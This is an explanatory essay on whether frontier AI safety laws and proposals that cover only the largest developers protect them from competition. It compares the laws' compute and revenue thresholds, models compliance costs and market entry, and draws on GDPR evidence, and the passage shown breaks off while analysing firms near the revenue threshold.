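# Whether AI Rules That Cover Only the Largest Developers Protect Them from Competition

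## Which developers the rules cover and what they must do

Several AI safety laws and bills place their heaviest duties only on the largest developers of AI models. The European Union adopted the first of these laws in 2024, and California followed in 2025. New York, Illinois and members of the US Congress have since written their own. Most require a developer to assess whether its models could cause a disaster, publish a plan for preventing one, and tell a government agency when something goes wrong. These duties don't apply to a start-up that builds a tutoring app on another company's model.

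Exempting small developers is the usual answer to an old objection that regulation might shelter the large developers it is meant to restrain. A company with billions in sales can pay lawyers, testers and auditors more easily than a rival with forty employees can. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the federal FRONTIER Act, defended the bill on these grounds in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. He said it concerns only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and lets smaller innovators get on with building. Critics reply that a small firm that succeeds will eventually outgrow its exemption, and that its customers may demand the same paperwork before then.

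An incumbent is an established firm, here one of the few largest AI developers. A competitive moat is a lasting advantage that stops rivals from taking an incumbent's customers or profits. A barrier to entry, which is a narrower concept, is a cost that new firms must bear to compete and that incumbents do not bear, or bear more easily. A rule can strengthen a moat without raising a barrier to entry. For example, if business customers came to trust supervised developers more than unsupervised ones, incumbents would gain even if newcomers had no compliance costs.

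A coverage threshold is the figure above which a law's duties apply to a model or a company. Most AI rules begin with a compute threshold, based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would need 10^7 seconds, a little under four months, to perform 10^26 operations. Several rules add a revenue threshold, based on a company's sales, or a combined threshold, which a developer must meet on two measures at once.

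### The thresholds side by side

The table sets out the main laws and proposals. The figures for the FRONTIER Act come from the version introduced in July 2026.

| Law or proposal | Compute threshold | Further test for the heavier duties | Main duties above every threshold | Duties of developers that pass only the compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million in yearly revenue, counted with affiliates | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on risks from internal use | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
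| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 (takes effect January 2027) | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | Close to California's, with faster incident reports | Close to California's |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | On California's pattern | On California's pattern | Safety framework, transparency, incident reports | On California's pattern |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption that the developer can contest | None | Evaluate models; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | The full set, whatever the developer's revenue |
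| FRONTIER Act, large tier | More than 10^26 FLOP | Over 36 months: more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Framework, yearly audit, registration, risk summaries | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | More than 10^26 FLOP | Over 36 months: more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | All of the above, plus continuing review by a licensed outside body | As for the large tier |
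| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Framework, risk reports, outside evaluation, security programme | None |

California's definitions, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, have become the model for other American rules. A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material changes. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, such a model. The definition also depends on the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a start-up that downloads a finished frontier model and adjusts it lightly seems to fall outside it.

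A large frontier developer is one that had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of its affiliates. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A laboratory with thirty staff and no sales therefore counts as large if a corporation with revenue above the threshold controls it, while an independent laboratory with the same staff, chips and model does not. The revenue need not come from AI, so a supermarket chain with enough revenue would count as large from its first frontier model.

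These rules address extreme harms. California's statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. Ordinary complaints about AI products, such as bias or bad advice, fall under other laws, which often apply regardless of a company's size.

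### California and the states that followed it

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a set of protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue falls below SB 53's revenue threshold for writing a framework, but it still has other duties under the law. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that covers matters such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against employees who warn of such a risk. The statute's civil penalty of up to $1 million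 per violation applies only to large frontier developers, so a developer below the threshold does not face it for breaking these rules.

According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have joined California in enacting oversight based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's legislature first passed a bill with a different design, but amendments in March 2026 brought it close to the California text. The two laws still differ on the deadline for incident reports, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as closely related statutes. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks that extends beyond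 the United States.

Because these state laws are similar, a developer already above the threshold can reuse most of the framework it wrote for one state in the next, which lowers the cost of complying with each further law. A firm whose revenue passes $500 million can also become subject to the heavier duties of more than one state at about the same time.

### The European presumption

The EU AI Act, by contrast, has no revenue threshold. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will.

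Article 52 lets a developer contest the presumption of systemic risk. Along with its notification to the Commission, the developer may present evidence that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no such risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its status, though the developer can later ask for a reassessment. The Commission may also designate a model below 10^25 operations as one with systemic risk, using criteria that include the number of business users. Compute alone therefore doesn't determine which duties a small developer in Europe has.

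Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Other developers of general-purpose models have fewer duties. They must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of about 10^23 operations for a model to count as general-purpose. A European start-up can therefore have duties at a thousandth of SB 53's compute threshold, although Article 53 exempts many open-source developers from part of the documentation.

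### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The most finely graded scheme is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research.

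The bill's dollar thresholds cover the preceding 36 months. That works out to yearly averages of about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in AI spending for the large tier, and about $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion for the very large tier. Affiliates also count towards these thresholds, and a developer's status can change on the first day of any month. The FRONTIER Act counts security and evaluation as AI spending, so money a developer spends on testing its models for danger moves it towards the next tier.

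A start-up that has raised a great deal of venture capital but sold very little could be a large frontier developer under the federal bill while falling well below California's $500 million threshold. But a developer with almost no sales would stay in the federal bill's lowest tier however much it spent, because a developer must meet both of the bill's tests to leave that tier. A laboratory that spent $4 billion a year on research and released no product would have fewer obligations than a competitor with a tenth of its budget and a modest subscription business.

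Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report covers the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, and any catastrophic risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework. Only large developers must have a framework, so reports from the lowest tier may well include no such assessments. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

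Large frontier developers take on much more. They must:

- publish a frontier AI framework, review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days;
- hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have followed the framework, and publish a redacted copy of the audit report;
- send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months;
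- register with the Commerce Department, disclose their main owners and pay a fee that covers the cost of the register.

After the bill's initial one-year grace period, a developer has 90 days from when it first qualifies as large to meet the framework, audit and registration requirements.

The highest tier adds an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses. It judges whether a developer's plan is good enough, which is harder than an auditor's task of checking whether the developer has followed the plan. The organisation has access to unredacted records and must report at least every six months.

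The FRONTIER Act's lowest tier has lighter requirements than the other two, but they are still stricter than those of its Californian counterpart. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model) is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Under the FRONTIER Act, the access alone is enough. The federal deadline is also shorter, and the federal fine applies to all three tiers. It can reach $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. A developer with $15 million in yearly sales could in principle be fined $30 million for a transparency report that is thirty days late. A court would probably not go that far, but a start-up's investors and lawyers would have to take the possibility into account.

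The government's emergency powers have no minimum revenue threshold either. According to a summary of the bill from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating such an order carries fines of up to $10 million a day. This breadth is reasonable because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. But it also means that calling smaller frontier developers "exempt" can mislead, since they would still be subject to these orders.

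### Full exemption and lighter duties

Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, proposed a scheme that does contain a full exemption. Its Advanced AI Framework, addressed mainly to the US federal government, would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The $500 million figure would rise with inflation. Developers that don't meet this test would have no obligations under the scheme.

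Covered developers would have to publish a safety framework and certify each year that they had complied with it. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months, engage an independent evaluator to publish a review of it, and report critical incidents within 15 days. Their security programmes would have to include regular attempts to break into their own systems. Anthropic also sets out options for letting a government agency block unsafe models. The company would be covered by the rules, which its supporters and critics interpret in opposite ways.

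Because Anthropic's test joins its conditions with "or", it would cover a developer with no sales and a $2 billion research budget, which the FRONTIER Act would leave in the lowest tier. The lower compute threshold also widens coverage, while the revenue and spending tests narrow it.

Two hypothetical companies show how much the schemes differ. The first is an independent start-up that has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. In each of the past three years, it earned $20 million and spent $400 million on AI. In California, it is a frontier developer with the lighter duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, its three-year totals of $60 million and $1.2 billion make it a large frontier developer, so it must publish a framework and hire an auditor. If it offers the model in Europe, it has all the systemic-risk duties there unless it persuades the Commission otherwise. Under Anthropic's proposal,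 it is fully exempt.

The second company earns $2 billion a year from AI and has never used more than 4 × 10^25 operations to train a model. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do not cover it, but the EU AI Act and Anthropic's proposal apply to it in full. So no one can check a claim that "small developers are exempt" or that the rules burden start-ups without knowing which law it refers to.

Some AI laws have no exemption for small firms. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) notes that it applies to open-source developers, start-ups and frontier laboratories alike. The sponsors of the Great American AI Act presented freeing smaller developers from AB 2013 as a benefit of their draft. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft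 would do this through a three-year clause overriding state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Another Californian law, SB 942, has a size threshold based on users, requiring companies with more than a million a month to mark AI-generated images, audio and video.

A federal law that overrides state law can help or hurt small firms. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Frontier developers below California's revenue threshold have duties under that state's law but face no fine for breaching them. Under the Act, they would have had similar duties, with daily fines for breaches. But they would also have had one set of rules to follow instead of several, which helps a firm with few lawyers more than a firm with many.

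### The bills of late 2026

Members of Congress have since proposed stronger rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals under discussion in early December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They would not override stronger state laws, so a developer could have to meet both federal and state requirements.

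The bills differ more in the duties they impose than in their structure. The MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

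Hashim and colleagues compare the powers the bills create but give no coverage thresholds. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, also refers to "frontier labs" without a figure for compute or revenue. July's three tiers might not carry over into the revised FRONTIER Act.

The choice of threshold matters more as the duties grow. A start-up covered by a transparency law loses some weeks of staff time. Under a licensing law, it cannot sell its model until an agency approves it, and a firm with one product and eight months of cash is much less able to wait than a firm with ten products. Licences are a standard example of a barrier to entry for this reason. An exemption that works tolerably well for SB 53 might therefore be too narrow for something like the MONITOR Act.

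### How a size-limited rule could still favour incumbents

The most familiar way that rules can favor large firms is through fixed compliance costs, which do not grow with a firm's size. An exemption removes these costs for firms below the threshold, at least on paper. But a firm that has just crossed the threshold must adopt a framework, hire an auditor and answer to a regulator within months, while its largest rivals have had all three for years. If the added cost is high enough, some firms may choose to stay small, and incumbents would face fewer challengers of their own size.

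The threshold may also be in the wrong place. Compute, revenue and research spending are proxies for danger and for the ability to pay, and the invented companies above show how easily these measures give conflicting results. Even with a well-placed threshold, the rules may still affect exempt firms. Large customers, insurers and investors can ask an exempt firm for the documents that the law requires only of its bigger competitors, and an exempt firm may comply early because it expects the law to apply to it later.

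Besides imposing costs, regulation can improve a covered developer's reputation. A developer that has passed an outside review can show the result to a bank or a hospital, and an exempt developer may have nothing comparable to offer. The number of covered developers can also change as legislatures and agencies revise the thresholds, training runs grow, and inflation reduces the real value of a fixed dollar amount. A rule written for five companies may eventually cover fifty.

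## How compliance costs favour large firms, and what an exemption changes

Writing a safety framework takes about as much work for a developer with one million customers as for one with a hundred million. If complying with a rule costs F dollars a year and a firm has q customers, compliance adds F/q dollars a year to the average cost per customer. When F is $10 million, that is $10 for the smaller developer and ten cents for the larger one. A uniform rule therefore raises average costs most for small firms.

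An exemption removes the compliance cost F for the firms it would burden most. Among the firms that remain covered, the same cost still takes a larger share of the smaller firms' sales. A cost of $10 million is 2% of sales for a developer that earns $500 million a year and 0.1% for one that earns $10 billion.

### Raising rivals' costs

The fixed-cost argument explains why a uniform rule hurts small firms, but not why a large firm would gain, since it pays too. Steven Salop and David Scheffman's 1983 article *Raising Rivals' Costs* explains how it can. A firm can profit from a measure that increases its own costs if the measure hurts its rivals enough. The rivals then sell less or charge more, the market price goes up, and the firm comes out ahead if the price rises by more than its own average cost. This can work without bankrupting the rivals, which makes it safer than a price war, in which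 the aggressor loses money at once and may never earn it back.

In 1968 the economist Oliver Williamson analysed an example from coal mining. In the Pennington litigation, a small mining company alleged that large mechanised mines had agreed with the miners' union to impose a high wage on the whole industry. The wage raised the large mines' costs too, but it raised the small mines' costs more because they used more labour per ton of coal.

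An AI safety law could work in a similar way if it applied to everyone. Anthropic wrote in a letter about SB 53 that the bill's requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow" (reproduced in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Such companies would pay little extra to comply, because they already employ the evaluators and publish the reports. A newcomer would have to hire evaluators and set up reporting from scratch. SB 53 exempts it from most of that work while its revenue stays below the threshold.

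### A market with two firms

A simple model shows how an exemption reverses the result. It is named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, a French economist of the nineteenth century. Two firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much to sell while taking the other's quantity as given. The price is a − Q, where Q is their combined output, so it falls as they sell more. Each unit costs c to supply. A rule adds t_I to the incumbent's cost per unit and t_E to the entrant's. The most profitable outputs are then:

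- incumbent: q_I = (a − c − t_I − q_E) / 2
- entrant: q_E = (a − c − t_E − q_I) / 2

Solving the two equations together gives:

- incumbent: q_I = (a − c − 2t_I + t_E) / 3
- entrant: q_E = (a − c − 2t_E + t_I) / 3

In this market, a firm's profit before fixed costs equals the square of its output, so the two rise and fall together. The incumbent gains from the rule only if t_E is more than twice t_I. Salop and Scheffman's strategy therefore requires a rule that burdens the entrant much more than the incumbent.

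An exemption sets t_E to zero. If only the incumbent pays a cost of t per unit, its output falls by 2t/3 and the entrant's rises by t/3. Total output falls by t/3 and the price rises by the same amount, so customers bear part of the cost. The table gives illustrative figures for a market where a is $100, c is $10 and output is in millions of units.

| Rule | Incumbent's output | Entrant's output | Price | Incumbent's profit | Entrant's profit |
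|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 30 million | 30 million | $40 | $900 million | $900 million |
| $9 a unit on both firms | 27 million | 27 million | $46 | $729 million | $729 million |
| $3 a unit on the incumbent, $12 on the entrant | 32 million | 23 million | $45 | $1,024 million | $529 million |
| $9 a unit on the incumbent, none on the entrant | 24 million | 33 million | $43 | $576 million | $1,089 million |

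The entrant's gain in the last row depends on a compliance cost that grows with sales, but the cost of most duties in the frontier AI laws doesn't. For example, a developer doesn't have to write another framework for each new subscriber. A fixed cost drops out of the equations above because it is the same however much the firm sells. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), which models competition between an incumbent and an entrant, treats fixed costs in a similar way. Fixed spending common to several active options cancels out when a firm compares them, while variable costs can change its choice. The t/3 effect is therefore relevant mainly to duties whose cost grows with sales, such as monitoring customers' use of a model for signs of weapons research. It is probably close to zero for a law based on documents and audits.

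### The decision to enter

Fixed costs matter earlier, when founders and investors decide whether to start the firm at all. Let V be the present value of the profits they expect, K the cost of entering the market and r the yearly discount rate. A cost of F a year forever is worth F/r today. Under a uniform rule, the firm enters if:

V > K + F/r

An exempt firm pays only if the law covers it later. If it expects this to happen with probability p, in T years' time, it enters if:

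V > K + p × (F/r) / (1 + r)^T

Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs $10 million a year and investors discount future costs at 15% a year. If the duties start at once, the present value of those costs is about $67 million. If there is a 5% chance that coverage starts in five years, the delay halves that value and the probability divides it by 20, leaving about $1.7 million.

A firm closer to the threshold gets less relief. A well-funded laboratory with an even chance of coverage in two years should count about $25 million in expected compliance costs. Under a revenue threshold, however, the firm pays only if it succeeds. Once its sales pass $500 million, the $10 million cost is at most 2% of its revenue, although the firm may have to take on many duties at once.

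The market in the table also shows why an incumbent might want a uniform rule. Suppose the entrant needs $880 million of its $900 million annual profit to repay the money it raised to enter, which leaves $20 million. If a uniform rule costs each firm $30 million a year, the entrant stays out. The incumbent, alone in the market, sells 45 million units at $55 and earns $2,025 million. After paying for compliance, it is $1,095 million a year better off than it was with a competitor. Under an exemption, the entrant comes in unless it expects to be covered soon, and the incumbent pays the $30 million but still has a competitor.

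But this rule deters only an entrant that would otherwise expect a profit of less than $30 million a year. One expecting $200 million would enter under either version. Whether compliance costs keep firms out of frontier AI therefore depends on how large those costs are.

### What frontier AI rules cost

California's legislature didn't estimate what SB 53 would cost developers. The fiscal analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) covers the cost to the state. The Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. These figures are for a version of the bill that included independent audits from 2030, a requirement the legislature later dropped. The department seems to have expected a modest number of reports, but a developer can spend far more writing a report than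 the department spends reading it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the duties in SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train.

A more detailed estimate is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). This organisation wanted binding rules for general-purpose models, and it priced the toughest version then under negotiation, the European Parliament's draft Article 28b. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it allowed for:

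- about €362,500 for internal evaluation, enough to pay five extra staff San Francisco salaries for three months;
- about €101,000 for external evaluation, including a second attempt in case the model fails the first;
- €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system.

The total is about €0.8 million, or 1.34% of the investment needed to build the model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, evaluation takes longer and the total is about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the investment. The Future Society concluded that the costs were negligible. Its figures also illustrate the fixed-cost problem. Compute rises a hundredfold and investment about 33-fold, but the compliance cost less than doubles, so the developer of the smaller model spends a share of its investment about nineteen times as large.

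The percentages depend on what counts as investment. The Future Society put the investment in GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at €457 million, which includes the full price of chips that a developer can reuse for later models. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, puts the cost of training GPT-4 at around $100 million. The €1 million compliance bill would be roughly 1% of that figure instead of 0.22%, which is still a small share.

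There are stronger reasons to think the estimate is too low for the laws that followed. It counts only the extra work for developers that already have teams testing their models for dangerous behaviour, and a new firm might have no such team. The estimate also leaves out security, though the final EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to protect them against theft. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, noted that no AI company then met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. Complying with a rule that required this level could cost much more than the evaluations and documents in The Future Society's budget.

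*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives a much higher percentage, an overhead of up to 17% of development costs, and costs of up to €400,000 for some AI systems. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% to a 2021 study by Laurer and colleagues, which predates the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The study concerned high-risk systems, the Act's category for products such as software that sorts job applications. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated in 2024 that compliance for such a system would cost roughly $600,000 initially and $100,000 a year afterwards. The same article notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives no cost figure for their developers and says only that work on systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources".

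The 17% figure does not scale to a frontier model. On a $500 million training programme, it would come to $85 million, about sixty times The Future Society's highest estimate. A mostly fixed cost that takes up a large share of a small product's budget can be a tiny share of a large one's.

Stronger regulation would cost more. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected a proposed state commission overseeing certain frontier AI companies to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly paid for by fees, assessments and penalties. If five companies split a $30 million annual bill equally, each would owe $6 million a year before spending anything on its own compliance.

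Delay could cost more than fees. Under the approval system in *Certified Safe*, a developer would need permission before training a model above a compute threshold and again before deploying it. A start-up that spends $400 million a year would waste $100 million during a three-month wait for permission, unless it could put its staff and chips to other work. That is ten times the yearly compliance cost in the entry example.

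Together, these estimates suggest that the duties now in force cost a developer between one million and ten million dollars a year. The upper figure allows for several new models a year and for work that The Future Society left out. The range is a judgement from thin evidence. None of the estimates is based on a developer's accounts of what it spent to comply with SB 53 or the EU AI Act.

### The cost of training is the larger barrier

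Building a frontier model costs far more than this. The research group Epoch AI found in 2024 that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run had multiplied by 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts training programmes for the 2026 generation in the hundreds of millions of dollars. It projects $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027, based partly on a consultancy's figures.

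The final training run is only part of the expense of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to final training runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research, including unreleased models. Spending has grown quickly since then. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was paying almost $10 billion a quarter for compute and infrastructure, or about $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A compliance bill of $10 million would be about 0.025% of that annual spending.

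Belfield used the same reasoning to defend compute thresholds. He argued that organisations able to pay for a frontier training run can also afford regulatory scrutiny, and that compliance would cost a small fraction of what development does. He expected training on the scale possible by 2030 to need hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment, which no start-up could raise. If he is right, abolishing every AI safety law would do very little to help new firms reach the frontier.

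The argument is weaker for firms a short distance behind the leaders. Denain and Wu also examined two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose share offerings revealed their spending. Over one-year periods in 2024 and 2025, MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development, and Z.ai spent $216 million. A $10 million compliance bill would add about 7% to MiniMax's figure and 5% to Z.ai's. An investor would notice that increase, though it wouldn't ruin either company.

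Challengers may spend less than the leaders because they can learn from them which ideas work. Denain and Wu tested this by looking at the share of computing spending that went to final training runs, which should be higher for a firm that needs fewer experiments. The share was about 23% at MiniMax, 12% at Z.ai and 10% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share fits the theory but Z.ai's doesn't clearly fit, and Denain and Wu considered three companies too few to settle the question. If imitation does make it cheap to catch up, fixed compliance costs will be a larger part of a challenger's spending, and an exemption would be worth more than a comparison with Anthropic's budget suggests.

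Developers pay compliance costs on top of training costs. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) notes that the scale of foundation models concentrates development among a few well-resourced organisations and that compliance costs can reinforce concentration. A project that barely covers its training costs can fail because of a much smaller additional expense. But few projects are likely to be so close to breaking even that $10 million decides whether they fail, when the main expense is hundreds of millions of dollars and nobody can forecast revenue to within 10%.

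### What happened under the GDPR

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so evidence on how regulation affects entry has to come from other industries. The usual comparison is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 to organisations of every size that handle the personal data of people in the EU. Small organisations get little relief. Those with fewer than 250 employees can skip some record-keeping, but generally not if they handle personal data regularly.

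Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied how the regulation affected web technology vendors in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). These vendors provide websites with services such as advertising and audience measurement, and many of them receive data about visitors. The researchers recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the regulation took effect. One week afterwards, the websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. Concentration among the vendors had risen by 17%, on an index that adds up the squares of firms' market shares. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors, and the relative shares of vendors owned by Google and Facebook grew.

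By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels. The effect lasted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. The study is therefore good evidence that a uniform rule can quickly shift business towards large firms, but weaker evidence that the shift lasts.

The GDPR study applies only partly to AI. The GDPR did not exempt small vendors, so the study can't show what an exemption would have done. The vendors also lost business because of decisions by their customers, who faced legal risks of their own. Exempting small vendors would have cut their costs but left their customers' risks in place. Customers can likewise pass duties on to exempt AI developers.

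Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied exit and entry in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), which followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. In their model of the long-run market, consumers got about a third less benefit from apps with the GDPR than without it.

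This last figure comes from the model and doesn't include any value that people place on better privacy. The exit and entry figures rely largely on comparisons over time, which can't fully separate the effects of the GDPR from those of other changes in the app market during 2018. Even so, a halving of entry is a large effect, and the entry condition predicts such a fall when a uniform rule adds a fixed cost to products that cost little to make.

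The size of the effect should not carry over to frontier AI. One programmer can write an app in a few weeks, so a modest legal bill may exceed the app's lifetime earnings. A laboratory that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has already raised a great deal of money. A rule with a size threshold would also have exempted most of these apps, so the study is better evidence for an exemption than against AI laws that already contain one.

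Another part of the argument applies more easily to AI laboratories. The long-run loss is large because nobody can tell in advance which new app will become popular, so a fall in entry removes future successes along with the failures. Nobody can tell in advance which new AI laboratory will succeed, either. There are far fewer laboratories than apps, and a rule that deterred only two or three could still keep out the one that would have challenged the incumbents.

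### Compliance costs across American firms

Among American businesses in general, the compliance burden doesn't simply shrink as firms grow. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) combined data on the occupations in each workplace with descriptions of each occupation's tasks to estimate how much of a firm's wage bill pays for regulatory compliance. The share averaged between 1.34% and 3.33% from 2002 to 2014, depending on how broadly they defined compliance work. The total came to $239 billion in 2014.

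The share spent on compliance is highest among mid-sized firms. In the version published in *The Review of Financial Studies*, Trebbi and Zhang report that the share for firms with around 500 employees is about 47% greater than for the smallest firms and 18% greater than for the largest. The largest firms' share is therefore about a quarter greater than the smallest firms'. If every firm paid the same fixed cost, the smallest firms would have the highest share.

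Exemptions are a plausible reason for this pattern. Many American regulations exempt firms with fewer than a certain number of employees. A firm that outgrows these exemptions takes on new fixed costs, which it can spread over more output if it keeps growing. Weaker enforcement against small firms could produce a similar curve, and the researchers developed a method to separate the effect of enforcement from that of the requirements.

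The measure covers a firm's own employees but not what the firm pays outside lawyers and accountants. It could therefore understate costs at small firms, which are less likely to have a compliance department. A Cato Institute research brief cites industry surveys in which outside advisers account for 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. These are averages for whole sectors, however, and a start-up with thirty employees might rely on outside lawyers for nearly all its legal work.

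For AI, the study supports the idea that the smallest firms can escape much of the burden and that mid-sized firms may bear more of it than the largest. Its exact percentages are less useful because they come from thousands of rules across the whole economy, and an AI developer with 500 employees may have more revenue than a manufacturer with 20,000. The study also can't measure how many firms were deterred from entering, because firms that never opened have no wage bills to examine.

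## What happens to firms growing towards the threshold

A small firm benefits from an exemption only until it becomes a serious competitor. Under SB 53, a frontier developer whose yearly revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million moves from the lighter duties to the full set. Economists call this sudden jump a cliff.

Firms just below the threshold matter more for competition than firms far below it. A start-up with $5 million in sales takes almost no business from the largest developers, while one with $450 million is probably bidding for some of the same contracts. If the second firm stops growing to stay below the threshold, the incumbents keep customers they would otherwise have lost, even though the firm never paid anything to comply. An exemption meant to stop the rules from protecting incumbents could therefore protect them from firms approaching the threshold.

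### The arithmetic of crossing

How strong this temptation is depends on the cost of the duties and the profit a firm makes on extra sales. Let T be the revenue threshold, F the yearly cost of the duties and m the profit margin. A firm just below the threshold earns m × T. Above it, a firm with revenue R earns m × R − F. It is no worse off for having crossed once its revenue reaches:

R = T + F/m

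Suppose the revenue threshold is $500 million and complying costs $10 million a year. A firm with a 20% margin before that cost makes about $100 million just below the threshold, but about $90 million once its revenue reaches $501 million. Its revenue has to grow by another $50 million or so, to $550 million, before its profit returns to $100 million.

The time a firm spends in this range depends on its growth rate g:

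time in years = ln(1 + F/(m × T)) / ln(1 + g)

The table applies the formula to the $10 million cost and to a cost of $100 million, roughly the cost of the three-month licensing delay in the previous section.

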